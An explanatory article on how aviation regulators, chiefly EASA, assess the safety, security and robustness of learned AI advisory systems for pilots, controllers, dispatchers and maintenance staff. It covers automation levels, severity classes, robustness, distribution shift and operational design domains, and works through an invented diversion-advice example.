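# Safety, security and robustness of AI assistants in aviation

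## Aviation AI assistants and how aviation grades risk

An aviation AI assistant is a computer system that informs or advises a person making an operational decision, and whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. Its users are pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers, and the flight dispatchers who plan flights and follow them from the ground. Autopilots, which fly the aircraft rather than advise a person, have been in use for decades. But engineers wrote the rules of a conventional autopilot one by one and can give the reason for each. They can't do that with a learned system, and the industry developed its methods for showing that equipment is safe enough around systems with written rules.

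### Assistants in use, on trial and proposed

FOR-DEC AI, from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, is one of the newest cockpit assistants. It helps a crew organise operational information, compare options and spot what is still uncertain. Its name comes from a decision checklist that pilots already know: facts, options, risks, decision, execution, check. AVweb reported that in September 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) picked it as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at the agency's AI Days conference in Cologne. Conference attendees voted on the medals. The company's undated investor brochure, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, claims validation in an Airbus A350 full flight simulator but gives no figures for how often the advice was right. It also lists certification as something the company is seeking funding for. FOR-DEC AI is therefore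 still on its way to approval, and being a finalist does not mean that EASA has approved it.

Research groups have built several similar systems. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has developed IPAS, a demonstrator that helps crews choose alternative routes and airports when time is short (DLR, *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit*, 2026). In *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit*, its developers Djartov and Würfel (2025) write that IPAS currently focuses on choosing an airport in a mid-flight emergency and also serves as a research platform. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar re-routing assistant, developed jointly by Embraer, Thales and two partners in Bordeaux. A second DLR system, AIR-DA, tracks the radio exchange between pilots and controllers and helps the crew follow instructions during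 taxiing and take-off. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, pilots flew three situations in a cockpit simulator, each once with the assistant and once without it.

In air traffic control, the most ambitious of these systems is DLR's digital controller, DIRC. It can advise the human controller, take over certain tasks, and agree with the controller on who does what. In DLR's simulations, a human and DIRC together handled up to 25 percent more traffic than the current maximum for an airspace sector. This figure comes from the system's developer and measures capacity, not safety. *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface (Version 1.0.0)* (Berro, Stefani and Christensen, 2026) is a smaller prototype that lets a controller tell a conflict-resolution tool in ordinary language how to keep two aircraft apart.

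Alaska Airlines dispatchers use an AI assistant in daily service. After a six-month trial, the airline announced in 2021 that they would use Flyways, a program from Airspace Intelligence that predicts weather and traffic along a route and proposes changes, which the dispatcher accepts or rejects. For maintenance, EASA includes two use cases in Issue 02 of its AI Concept Paper (March 2024), its guidance on machine learning. One uses records of how an aircraft has flown to time its corrosion inspections, and the other looks for damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermographic images. Both are demonstrations that EASA uses to try out its guidance.

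Flyways is the only one of these systems in routine use, and no aircraft's type certificate covers it because it runs on the ground. The cockpit and control-room systems are research prototypes or products not yet certified. Some learned systems are closer to certification. EASA has said that it already applies its first concept papers to certification projects through "special conditions", which are extra requirements for a single design whose new technology the ordinary rules don't cover.

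### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how much decision-making they take over from a person. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, gives four levels, from 0 to 3, and the concept paper splits each of Levels 1 to 3 in two. The scheme draws on a model by Parasuraman and colleagues (2000), which divides the work that automation can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The scheme also uses authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval.

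| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the person | Systems that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not affected | Sorting of sensor data |
| 1A | Improves the information a person sees | Full | AIR-DA; damage detection in images |
| 1B | Helps a person choose among options | Full | FOR-DEC AI; IPAS; Flyways |
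| 2A | Decides or acts automatically under a person's direction | Full | Automatic set-up of the aircraft for an approach |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares out tasks with the person | Partial | DIRC |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who steps in on an alert | Limited | A fleet of drones under one supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | No system named here |

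The last column classifies the named assistants based on their developers' descriptions; EASA has not ruled on them. The word "assistant" does not fit DIRC well, because it does more than advise: it carries out tasks itself.

Most assistants belong at Level 1B, which is broad enough to include systems that show only some of the possible options and systems that make a single suggestion, such as a radio frequency, that the pilot can accept or amend. Developers must classify the whole system by the highest level it can reach, and that level stays fixed even if the crew uses only the simpler functions on a given day. One job can span several levels. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, a study of another assistant, compares decision support, cooperative assistance and collaborative assistance for diverting around bad weather. The pilot states a goal, such as passenger comfort, and the assistant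 looks for a route that serves it.

The boundary between Level 1 and Level 2A is unclear. The concept paper puts a system at Level 2A if it carries out a course of action automatically, even if a person made the decision. But according to a note in the same guidance, Level 1 systems can also act automatically, and those actions don't affect the classification. An assistant that loads the route to the chosen airport into the flight computer could therefore be classified at either level. EASA says to assume the higher level in doubtful cases.

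The level measures how authority is divided between the crew and the assistant, not how dangerous the assistant is. A Level 1B assistant leaves every decision to the crew, but its advice can affect whether an aircraft reaches a usable runway, and a crew can come to rely on advice that is usually right.

### Learned models and specified software

Conventional aviation software begins with requirements. For example, a program that lists airports where an aircraft could land might be required to remove any airport whose longest open runway is shorter than the landing distance the aircraft needs. Engineers break this into smaller requirements, such as where the runway length comes from and what happens if the figure is missing, then write code for each and test the code against it. A reviewer can trace code back to the requirements to find code that no requirement justifies, and trace requirements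 to the code to find any that nobody implemented. EASA calls this discipline "development assurance".

A learned model comes about differently. In supervised learning, the kind that Issue 02 treats in most depth, developers collect examples that pair an input with the right answer. For a program that ranks airports, an input might be the weather, the fuel and the runways on some past flight, and the right answer the airport that experienced pilots judged best. The model computes a score from the input with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A cost function measures how far the model's answer lies from the right one. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the average cost over all the examples smaller:

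average cost = (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n inputs, yᵢ is its right answer, f is the model with weights w, and L measures how bad a single mistake is. Training repeats the adjustment many times.

An engineer could read and dispute a model with three weights, one each for distance, runway length and crosswind, but most modern models are neural networks, which have thousands to billions of weights. A neural network passes its input through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives (x) by its weights (W), adds a constant (b), and applies a simple curve or threshold (φ). The result, h = φ(Wx + b), is the input to the next layer. Stacking layers lets the network represent complicated relations between input and output. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of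 one. It writes by repeating this prediction, each time adding the result to the text so far. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, after which it can summarise a weather report or answer a question about a manual.

Engineers can trace every line of the code that runs a neural network to a requirement, but they cannot do this for any single weight. The code performs operations such as multiplying and adding numbers, and it would be the same whether the network ranked airports well or badly. The difference lies in the weights. If the developers wanted the network to rank airports near a hospital higher when a passenger is ill, a reviewer could not confirm that it does so by checking one place in the network. The preference may be spread over thousands of weights, or the network may not have learned it because the training examples included too few ill passengers. EASA's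 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities states that the behaviour of such systems "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

EASA's substitute is called learning assurance, and it takes its evidence from the data and the training instead of the code. Developers have to show that their examples are correct, complete and representative, and that the finished model meets a stated level of performance and can handle inputs that were not in its training data. To do this, they must declare the conditions the system is designed for. EASA calls these the operational domain for the system as a whole, and the operational design domain for the part that contains the model. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft of the next issue, reports that the draft describes the two domains as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer can no longer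 show which rule produced an output, but can show that the output arose inside the declared limits. This evidence is weaker than a written rule, which covers every case it mentions, because a learned model's behavior outside the tested cases has to be inferred.

Kairós says that FOR-DEC AI makes its reasoning traceable for the flight crew. This is a different sense of traceability, because a clear explanation on the pilot's screen doesn't connect any of the model's weights to a requirement. EASA separates the explanation a pilot needs in flight from the one an engineer or accident investigator needs.

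Issue 02 covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so the models do not keep learning in service. A frozen ranking model, run in the same way, gives the same output for the same input. Its errors are therefore present from the first day, unlike wear in a pump, and appear when a flight meets the conditions that trigger them.

### Severity classes and assurance levels

Aviation grades the risk of an aircraft system by how its failure would affect the flight. The more serious the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular on this subject for large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into five classes of increasing severity: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, whichever part was faulty. The table gives the customary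 meaning of each class, with its probability target per flight hour and assurance level.

| Class | Effect on the flight | Target per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew, such as a routine change of flight plan | About 10⁻³ or less, as a reference figure | D |
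| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less ("remote") | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too burdened to work reliably; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less ("extremely remote") | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less ("extremely improbable") | A |

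According to the training company Sassofia (2023), "catastrophic" used to cover any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, but regulators later reworded the definition to refer to multiple fatalities. They also split the old major class in two, creating the hazardous class.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from rough arithmetic. Historically, large aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷. Regulators then assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

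A fleet of a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates three million flight hours annually. If conditions occurred at the maximum rates the targets allow, a given major condition would occur in this fleet about 30 times a year, a hazardous one about once in three years, and a catastrophic one about once in 330 years.

The rules require more than a low probability of failure. Designers must also assume that any system may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. No single failure should cause a catastrophe or prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing. The encyclopaedia article *AC 25.1309-1* summarises this principle and the techniques for meeting it.

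The probability targets work well for hardware, where engineers can count how often a part breaks. Software does not break in that sense, and EASA notes that safety assessments normally put no number on its reliability. They use the assurance level instead. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, demands the most evidence about how the developers wrote, reviewed and tested it, while level E demands essentially none. This approach assumes that a strict enough process leaves few enough errors, so engineers do not infer from a level A certificate that the software fails once in a billion hours. Learned models fit this approach poorly because the loss of traceability weakens the process evidence, and because their errors occur at a measurable rate, which encourages engineers to use the kind of reliability figure they have avoided for software. For now, EASA accepts learned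 parts no higher than level C.

Air traffic control has its own scale, the software assurance level (SWAL), which runs from 1, the strictest, to 4. When EASA sets limits for AI, it groups SWAL 1 and 2 with levels A and B, and SWAL 4 with level D. The larger difference is that European air traffic rules define a "functional system" that includes procedures and people as well as equipment, whereas an aircraft system is a set of connected parts that together perform a function. A safety assessment for a control centre that adopts an assistant therefore includes the controllers from the start, and the provider sets its own safety criteria for the change.

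Risk grading is less settled for dispatch and maintenance. The concept paper lists air operations and maintenance among the fields that lack guidance on an initial safety assessment of this kind, and EASA plans to develop an AI-specific assessment for them. EASA's 2026 paper suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation needs qualification if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies the output. For example, a tool that checks images for damage might not need qualification if an inspector confirms every finding and every "no damage" result, but would need it if the inspector looks only at the images the tool has flagged.

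### The diversion assistant

A single invented system can carry these ideas through an example. The diversion assistant helps an airline crew that cannot continue to its destination, and it recommends where to land. Its nearest real relative is IPAS. It draws on four sources:

- weather reports and forecasts for the airports within reach;
- NOTAMs, the notices that tell pilots about temporary conditions such as a closed runway;
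- the aircraft's state, including position, fuel, weight and any failed equipment;
- the company's manuals, which contain limits for wind, runway length and much else.

A language model converts the text sources into entries that a program can use, for example that a certain runway is closed until six in the morning. A second learned model, the ranking model, uses these entries and the aircraft's state to score each airport within reach, then passes on the best three in order. The language model then writes a short explanation of the ranking for the crew.

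For example, an airliner might have 80 minutes of fuel left when thunderstorms close its destination. An AI assistant suggests three other airports. Alder is the nearest, but its long runway is closed under a NOTAM and the short one leaves little margin for landing. Birch is 15 minutes further and has a strong crosswind, though still within the company's limit. Cedar has the best weather, but flying there would use most of the remaining fuel. The assistant ranks Birch first, Cedar second and Alder third, with a sentence or two on each. The pilots can accept the first suggestion, choose another from the list, or pick an airport the assistant left out. They then enter the new route themselves.

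The diversion assistant is Level 1B because the crew chooses and acts. What EASA calls the AI constituent includes the two models and the ordinary software that prepares their inputs and formats their outputs. Learning assurance applies to this part. The rest, such as the screen and the data connections, is conventional equipment. In the example, the assistant counts as an aircraft system, so the severity classes apply to it.

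If the language model misreads the NOTAM for Alder, the mistake affects both the ranking and the explanation, so the two will still agree. The language model also writes the explanation without having computed the scores, so it can give the crew good reasons for preferring Birch that are not the reasons Birch ranked first.

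## What safe, secure and robust mean for an assistant

If the diversion assistant misreads the NOTAM for Alder and ranks that airport first, the crew could divert there even though its long runway is closed. That is a safety problem whatever caused the misreading. It is also a security problem if someone tampered with the NOTAM, and a robustness problem if the model reads the usual wording correctly but fails on an unusual abbreviation. A developer can't count good evidence for one of these properties as evidence for the other two.

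### The three definitions

An assistant is safe if using it carries no unacceptable risk. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and for aircraft systems the severity classes determine what risk is acceptable. EASA's information-security glossary defines a hazard as a condition or object with the potential to cause or contribute to an incident or accident. By that definition, the wrong ranking is a hazard even if the crew notice it and land somewhere else.

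Safety depends on use, so the same model, with the same error rate, can be safe with one airline and unsafe with another. Suppose the assistant ranks an unsuitable airport first in 1 of 200 diversions. Over central Europe, a crew that discovers the mistake on the way can usually reach another airport within minutes. Over the North Atlantic, the crew may not have enough fuel to reach another one.

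In aircraft certification, security means protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), from the American standards body RTCA, defines this as an event that could affect the aircraft through human action, such as unauthorised access to its systems or the modification or disruption of its data. Malware and forged data both count. A related standard, ED-202, excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming, according to the wording reproduced in the GlobalSpec catalogue. Malfunctions and natural disasters are also excluded because they are not intentional. The training slides in EU-LAC APP's *Cybersecurity in Aviation and ATM insights COCESNA ACCSA* add that "unauthorised" does not mean "unlawful". For example, if a mechanic plugs a personal laptop into an aircraft's data port without permission, the connection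 is unauthorised even if it breaks no law.

The European rule for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1319, is narrower than everyday computer security. DMD Solutions' *Cybersecurity Requirements for Airborne Systems* quotes it as requiring protection against interactions that may harm the safety of the aeroplane. EASA's guidance on complying with the rule, *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment*, likewise covers threats that could result in an unsafe condition. Someone who copies the ranking model's weights from an office server has breached information security, which Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper defines as preserving confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and availability. The theft alone doesn't endanger a flight, but it could later if the thief studies the copy to find inputs that mislead the model.

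An assistant can also become less secure without changing, because attackers keep learning about models like it after its developers have frozen it. EASA notes that no protection measure for learned systems has proved effective in all cases, and expects these systems' initial protection to degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology.

Robustness means that the assistant keeps acceptable performance when its inputs vary. This leaves open which variations count and what performance is acceptable. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises the European Union's AI Act for requiring robustness without specifying what developers must demonstrate or how. Technical sources disagree about the scope as well:

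- EASA has the broadest definition: keeping the level of performance "under all foreseeable conditions". It includes ordinary inputs the model has not seen before, edge cases (one rare value), corner cases (several rare values together), out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial inputs.
- A draft standard from the international bodies ISO/IEC defines a narrower property, stability, as an unchanged output under specified changes to the input.
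- The reference article *Robustness* limits the word to harsh conditions and excludes failures in normal operation.

Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) warn in *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA on approving learned systems, that EASA and ISO/IEC can use the same terms differently. No one can therefore check the claim "the assistant is robust" until it is made specific, as in "With wind reports wrong by up to 5 knots, the first-ranked airport meets every company limit in at least 99 of 100 test diversions."

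### Local robustness

The usual mathematical statement of robustness concerns a single input and its near neighbours:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here f is the ranking model, x is its input on one flight, and x′ is a slightly altered version of that input. The double bars measure the size of a difference. If x′ lies within a distance ε of x, the output may change by at most δ. EASA gives nearly the same condition, with ε and δ swapped, and calls it the stability of the model. The condition must hold for every x′ within that distance, whether a noisy sensor or an attacker altered the input.

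Limiting how far a model's scores can move does not by itself prevent its advice from changing. Suppose the model scores airports from 0 to 1 and gives Birch 0.71 and Cedar 0.68. Engineers have shown that a wind error of up to 5 knots changes no score by more than 0.02. Such an error could still lower Birch to 0.69 and raise Cedar to 0.70, and the crew would then see Cedar ranked first. The ranking is guaranteed to hold only if the gap between the two scores is more than twice the maximum change, which is 0.04 here.

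The formula also does not require f(x) to be right. A model that gives every airport the same score on every flight satisfies it for any ε, with δ equal to zero. A result for one flight does not carry over to others. If the aircraft has 80 minutes of fuel and ε covers five minutes either way, the result does not apply to an aircraft with 40 minutes. EASA wants developers to verify stability across the whole operational design domain, but says that formal methods, which use mathematical proof, seem limited to local evaluations so far.

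Distance is hard to define for an assistant's inputs. A difference of 5 could mean 5 knots of wind, 5 minutes of fuel or 5 metres of runway, so engineers have to scale the inputs or set a separate bound for each. Distance is even harder to define for text. Changing "closed until 0600" to "closed until 1600" in a runway notice alters one character but extends the closure by ten hours. A language model that ignored the change would count as robust under the formula, but its output would be wrong. Rewriting the same notice in full sentences changes nearly every character, but the output should stay the same.

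Even with numerical inputs, the right answer sometimes has to change abruptly. If the company's crosswind limit is 30 knots, Birch is acceptable at 29 and unacceptable at 31, but a model with a small δ would give it almost the same score at both speeds. Developers can instead have ordinary code remove any airport that breaks a limit before the model ranks the rest. The limit then holds exactly, but when the wind is close to 30 knots, a small error in the report can change whether Birch appears on the list.

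### Accuracy, reliability, generalisation and stable training

The table defines several terms that are easily confused with robustness. The definition of accuracy is the usual one in machine learning, and the others follow Issue 02. EASA took comments on a proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026, so their wording may change.

| Property | What it measures | How the assistant could have it and still give bad advice |
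|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of right answers on a given set of inputs | It is right in 98 of 100 test diversions, and the other two are the only ones with a closed runway |
| Reliability | The probability of performing a required function for a stated time without failure | It displays a ranking on every flight for a year, including the bad rankings |
| Generalisation | How well the model performs on unseen inputs from the same distribution as its training data | It does well on unseen flights like those in training and badly in weather it has never met |
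| Stability of training | How little the model changes when the training data change slightly | Every retrained version makes the same mistake |
| Resilience | The ability to keep operating after an error or fault | The weather link fails, and it ranks airports by an hour-old report |

A reliability figure depends on what counts as a failure. If the assistant must display a ranking of airports within ten seconds, engineers count software crashes and delays. If it must rank a usable airport first, the figure depends on how many flights trigger the model's errors. EASA took its definition of reliability from a 1996 guideline on assessing aircraft systems, where the familiar causes of failure were wear and breakage.

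Engineers measure generalisation by the gap between the error during development and the expected error in operation, |E_out − E_in|. A small gap does not make a model accurate, since a model that is wrong in 20 percent of cases both in development and in operation has a gap of zero. EASA treats generalisation as part of robustness, while Galibert and colleagues assigned them separate tasks in their project. Distinguishing them helps developers choose a remedy. For instance, a simpler model may generalise better but still perform badly when a wind sensor is faulty.

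Training is stable if it produces a similar model despite replaced examples, labelling errors or a different random starting point. If each diversion has one right answer, two versions of a model that each get 5 of the same 100 diversions wrong can disagree on as many as 10. After an update, a crew could therefore get different advice in a situation they know well, even though the model's accuracy has not changed. The European Defence Agency defines a related property, reproducibility, as the degree to which the same inputs and engineering process yield the same or a similar model. A test of training stability deliberately changes those inputs.

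### Hard cases

Suppose a NOTAM closes both runways at Alder, but the ranking model has learned to favour the nearest airport so strongly that it still puts Alder first. Engineers change the wind by a few knots and the fuel by a few minutes, and Alder stays first every time. The model passes the local robustness test but is unsafe. Defining robustness to include acceptable performance may not rule out such a model, because developers usually measure performance as an average. A model that is right in 97 of 100 test diversions, with or without noise in its inputs, may have an acceptable average even if it chooses a closed airport in the other three. The developers need a separate requirement that no closed runway ever appears on the list.

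Correct advice can also come too late. If an airliner is flying away from Birch at 8 nautical miles a minute, a three-minute wait for the ranking takes it 24 miles farther away. Flying back takes another three minutes, so the delay uses six of its 80 minutes of fuel. The ranking would still pass a test that only checks whether it is correct. Issue 02 therefore has developers set requirements for processing time when they transfer the trained model to the aircraft's computer. A delay is also a security matter if someone causes it deliberately, for example by flooding the data link, but not if the processor is just slow.

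A false position can come from a faulty receiver or from a spoofer, a person who transmits forged navigation signals. The same false position produces the same ranking and hazard in either case, but a protection that works against one cause may not work against the other. Two independent receivers rarely develop the same fault at once, so comparing them catches most faults, but one forged signal can give both the same wrong position, which the comparison would miss. Jamming is deliberate, but the ED-202 wording excludes it, so the safety assessment has to cover a receiver that loses its signal this way. The crew can't tell from the ranking whether a fault, spoofing or jamming has occurred, so they need a procedure that works for all three, such as checking the position against a source that does not use satellites.

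An assistant that always abstains gives no wrong advice, is perfectly robust by the formula, and can't be made to recommend a bad airport by an attacker. But it has no benefit, and it could do harm if crews wait for advice that never comes. EASA counts loss of function as a failure. Developers should therefore report how often the assistant answers and how often those answers are wrong. Suppose one version answers all 100 test diversions and gets 5 wrong, while another answers 80 and gets 2 wrong. The second has the lower error rate, 2.5 percent against 5 percent, but whether it is safer depends on which 20 diversions it declined. EASA expects its draft rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, to maintain the current level of safety and to bring benefits in innovation and efficiency. An assistant that never answers could meet only the first aim.

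### Failure without a fault

An assistant can give wrong advice even when none of its parts is broken. Suppose it ranks Birch first for a night diversion, although the airport's fire service shrinks after ten in the evening to below the level the company's manual requires for an aircraft of this size. The data links work, the language model reads every notice correctly, and the ranking model computes what its weights determine. But nobody wrote a requirement about fire cover, and almost all the training flights took place by day.

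ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, calls this a functional insufficiency. The term covers gaps in the specification, such as the missing requirement on fire cover, and limits in performance, such as a working camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. The circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour is called a "triggering condition", which here is the arrival at night. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then reduce the risk of the known hazardous ones and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

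EASA calls a mistake in requirements, design or implementation a development error, which covers a missing requirement. The term fits a performance limit less well. Suppose the developers required the language model to read 99 percent of NOTAMs correctly, and it does. The misreadings in the other 1 percent break no requirement, and every part still functions as built. EASA handles such cases by treating the model's wrong outputs as failure modes and estimating their probability from its measured performance. Issue 02 mentions "wrong decisions taken by a perfectly functioning system", but in a definition adapted from an EU expert group's work on trustworthy AI, outside the safety assessment.

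The search for triggering conditions should also work well in aviation. Issue 02 does not list ISO 21448 among its references, but EASA adapted its definition of the operational design domain from another road-vehicle standard, SAE J3016. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. A crew that stops checking the assistant's rankings is misusing it in a very similar way.

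The evidence carries over less well. Car makers can collect millions of kilometres of ordinary driving, whereas diversions are uncommon. If a triggering condition occurs in 1 of 1,000 diversions and an airline makes 200 diversions a year, the airline will meet that condition about once in five years. An automatic brake also acts on the car directly, whereas the assistant's advice causes harm only if the crew follow it, so the analysis has to include how they would notice the mistake. At Birch they would have to look up the fire cover themselves, and nothing on the screen would prompt them to. ISO 21448 leaves hardware faults and cyberattacks to other standards, so an applicant who borrowed its method would still need the usual safety and security assessments.

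### Conflicts between the properties

A filter in front of the ranking model can make the model's advice more robust by comparing each flight with the training data and withholding the ranking if the flight is too unusual. But an aircraft in an emergency, such as one with a failed engine and storms over its destination, may resemble few of the training flights. A strict filter could then leave the crew without advice when they have the least time to work out what to do themselves.

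Whether to withhold the advice depends on how the crew would do without it. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong in such an emergency, c the chance that the crew notice, and u the chance that they would make an equally serious mistake unaided. If crews always follow right advice and checking it costs no time, showing the ranking is safer when

p(1 − c) < u

Suppose an assistant's advice in an emergency is wrong 10 percent of the time and the crew catch 80 percent of the errors. Crews then follow wrong advice in 2 percent of emergencies. If crews without advice make mistakes in 5 percent, a filter that withholds the advice does harm. If the advice is wrong 30 percent of the time, crews follow wrong advice in 6 percent of emergencies, and the filter helps. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get because such emergencies are rare.

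A compromise is to withhold the ranking but still list the open runways and the weather, and explain why the ranking is missing, so that the crew would lose less. However, naming the exact limit the flight exceeded would also help an attacker with access to a copy of the system learn to stay just inside that limit.

Security checks can withhold good information in the same way. If the assistant rejects every weather report without a valid digital signature, it blocks forged reports, but also genuine ones from a weather station whose certificate has expired, which might include a warning of fog at Cedar. If it instead showed reports without a valid signature with a warning label, users would see the fog report, but also the forged ones.

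Security and safety conflict over when to update an assistant. Security engineers want to correct a weakness as soon as someone finds it. But retraining can change a model's answers to inputs unrelated to the weakness, so safety engineers have to verify the new version before it flies. Until they finish, the airline must either fly with a known weakness or switch the assistant off.

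## Distribution shift and inputs outside the design domain

Freezing an assistant's models keeps their weights constant, but weather, traffic, airports and company rules keep changing. Developers test the diversion assistant on past flights to estimate how often it gives good advice, and the estimate applies to future flights only if they resemble the past ones. "Distribution shift" is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it receives in service.

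### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as the weather, fuel and runways on one flight, and let y be the right answer, such as the best airport. P(x, y) is the probability that this input and this answer occur together. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes which situations arise and how often, and P(y | x) describes which answer is right in a given situation. The error rate of a frozen model f is a sum over all inputs:

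error rate = Σ P(x) · P(y ≠ f(x) | x)

Since f stays the same, the error rate can change only if one of the two factors does.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. Unfamiliar accents on the radio are an example, because an instruction means the same in any accent. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5 percent of words wrong in familiar accents and 20 percent in unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of the speech is in an unfamiliar accent, the overall error rate is 6.5 percent. If a foreign airline opens a base and that share grows to half, the error rate rises to 12.5 percent, although the recogniser is no worse at either kind of accent.

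Developers can predict this rise by weighting each test case by P_new(x) / P_old(x). Here every word in an unfamiliar accent counts five times (50/10), and every word in a familiar one about 0.56 times (50/90). The method fails for an accent missing from the test data, since P_old(x) is then zero. EASA therefore wants developers of language applications to consider the diversity of users, including their accents, when deciding what makes a data set representative.

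In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Suppose the airline lowers its crosswind limit for wet runways from 30 knots to 25. Birch, which was acceptable last month with a wet runway and 28 knots of crosswind, is now unacceptable for the same aircraft in the same weather. Concept shift can also affect a program that predicts how fast aircraft climb. If an airport introduces a noise procedure that uses less engine power after take-off, the same aircraft at the same weight climbs more slowly than before.

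Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on what the developers include in the input x. If the crosswind limit is one of the model's inputs, a new limit is a new input value, which a check on the inputs can detect. Such a check can't detect the change if the limit is only implicit in the training examples.

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be written as P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y). In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. For example, a model might look for lightning damage in photographs of aircraft panels. A burn mark looks the same in any season, but the share of damaged panels might rise from 2 percent in the training data to 10 percent after a stormy month. That multiplies the odds of damage by (10/90) / (2/98), or about 5.4. If the model gave a faint mark a 30 percent probability of being damage, and that was right for the training data, the right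 figure is now 70 percent. The model would still give 30 percent, so an inspector who opens only the images scored above 50 percent would miss the mark.

One event can cause all three kinds of shift. If an airline adds a larger aircraft type, its diverting flights will have different weights and fuel loads, and a large airport will more often be the right place to divert. If the aircraft type isn't among the inputs, the right airport for a given weather and fuel state will also change.

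### Writing down the OD and the ODD

To notice that conditions have changed, developers need a record of the conditions they designed for. EASA has them start with operational scenarios, including some in which the system performs badly, and derive the operational domain (OD) of the whole system from these. They then set the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) for the AI constituent and trace each one to the OD where a matching parameter exists. (Car makers use "ODD" for the whole vehicle system's conditions, which EASA calls the OD.)

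EASA doesn't prescribe a format for describing operating conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) proposes a table adapted from a road-vehicle standard. It sorts conditions into scenery (whatever stays in place), environment (mainly weather, but also data connections) and dynamic elements (the aircraft itself and other traffic). Each row marks a condition as included or excluded. For the operational design domain (ODD), the paper adds a group for parameters that come from other parts of the system, and columns for each value's expected distribution and its source, such as a sensor.

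The table below applies this format to the diversion assistant, with invented values.

| Group | Condition | OD | ODD | Expected distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Region | Europe; ocean crossings excluded | Same | 70% central Europe | Aircraft position |
| Scenery | Distance to airport (nautical miles) | 0–600 | 0–600, but at most 8 × (fuel in minutes − 30) | Mostly under 200 | Position and airport database |
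| Environment | Visibility at airport | 300 m or more | 800 m or more | 90% above 5 km | Weather reports |
| Dynamic | Fuel remaining | 40–240 minutes | 30–300 minutes | Centred near 90 | Fuel sensors |
| Dynamic | Failed systems | None or one; more excluded | Same | None in 95% | Aircraft monitoring |
| Other system parts | Age of weather report | Not set | 0–60 minutes | Mostly under 30 | Data link |
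| Other system parts | NOTAM text | English | English with standard abbreviations | 98% standard wording | NOTAM service |

The ODD for visibility is narrower than the OD because, in this example, the ranking model performed too poorly in tests with visibility below 800 metres. EASA allows a narrower range and, in exceptional cases, a wider one. The fuel range is wider so that a crew with 40 minutes of fuel left is not at the edge of the training data.

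The distance row depends on the fuel row because, in the format of Werner and colleagues, the system has to work in every combination of the included values. At 8 nautical miles a minute, with 30 minutes of fuel kept in reserve, an aircraft with 80 minutes of fuel can reach airports up to 400 miles away, while one with 50 minutes can reach only 160. If the two ranges were independent, they would include the combination of an aircraft with 50 minutes of fuel and an airport 500 miles away.

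The format treats any condition missing from the table as having no effect, and developers have to check that this is true. Fire cover at night is missing here, so the table repeats the gap in the requirements that made Birch a bad choice after 10 p.m. Expert review, which EASA expects, is the main chance to find such omissions.

The distribution column covers changes that the ranges do not. If crews began asking for advice later, with 40 to 60 minutes of fuel left instead of about 90, every flight would still be inside the ODD. But the average performance measured in testing would no longer apply, because the tests used a different mix of flights.

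### Checking that the data cover the domain

Even a large data set has no examples for most of an ODD. If developers divide each of the seven conditions in the table into four steps, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. A data set of 5,000 past diversions would have no example of at least 11,384 of them. Some of these combinations are impossible, and the model may interpolate well across others, but developers can't identify which by counting examples.

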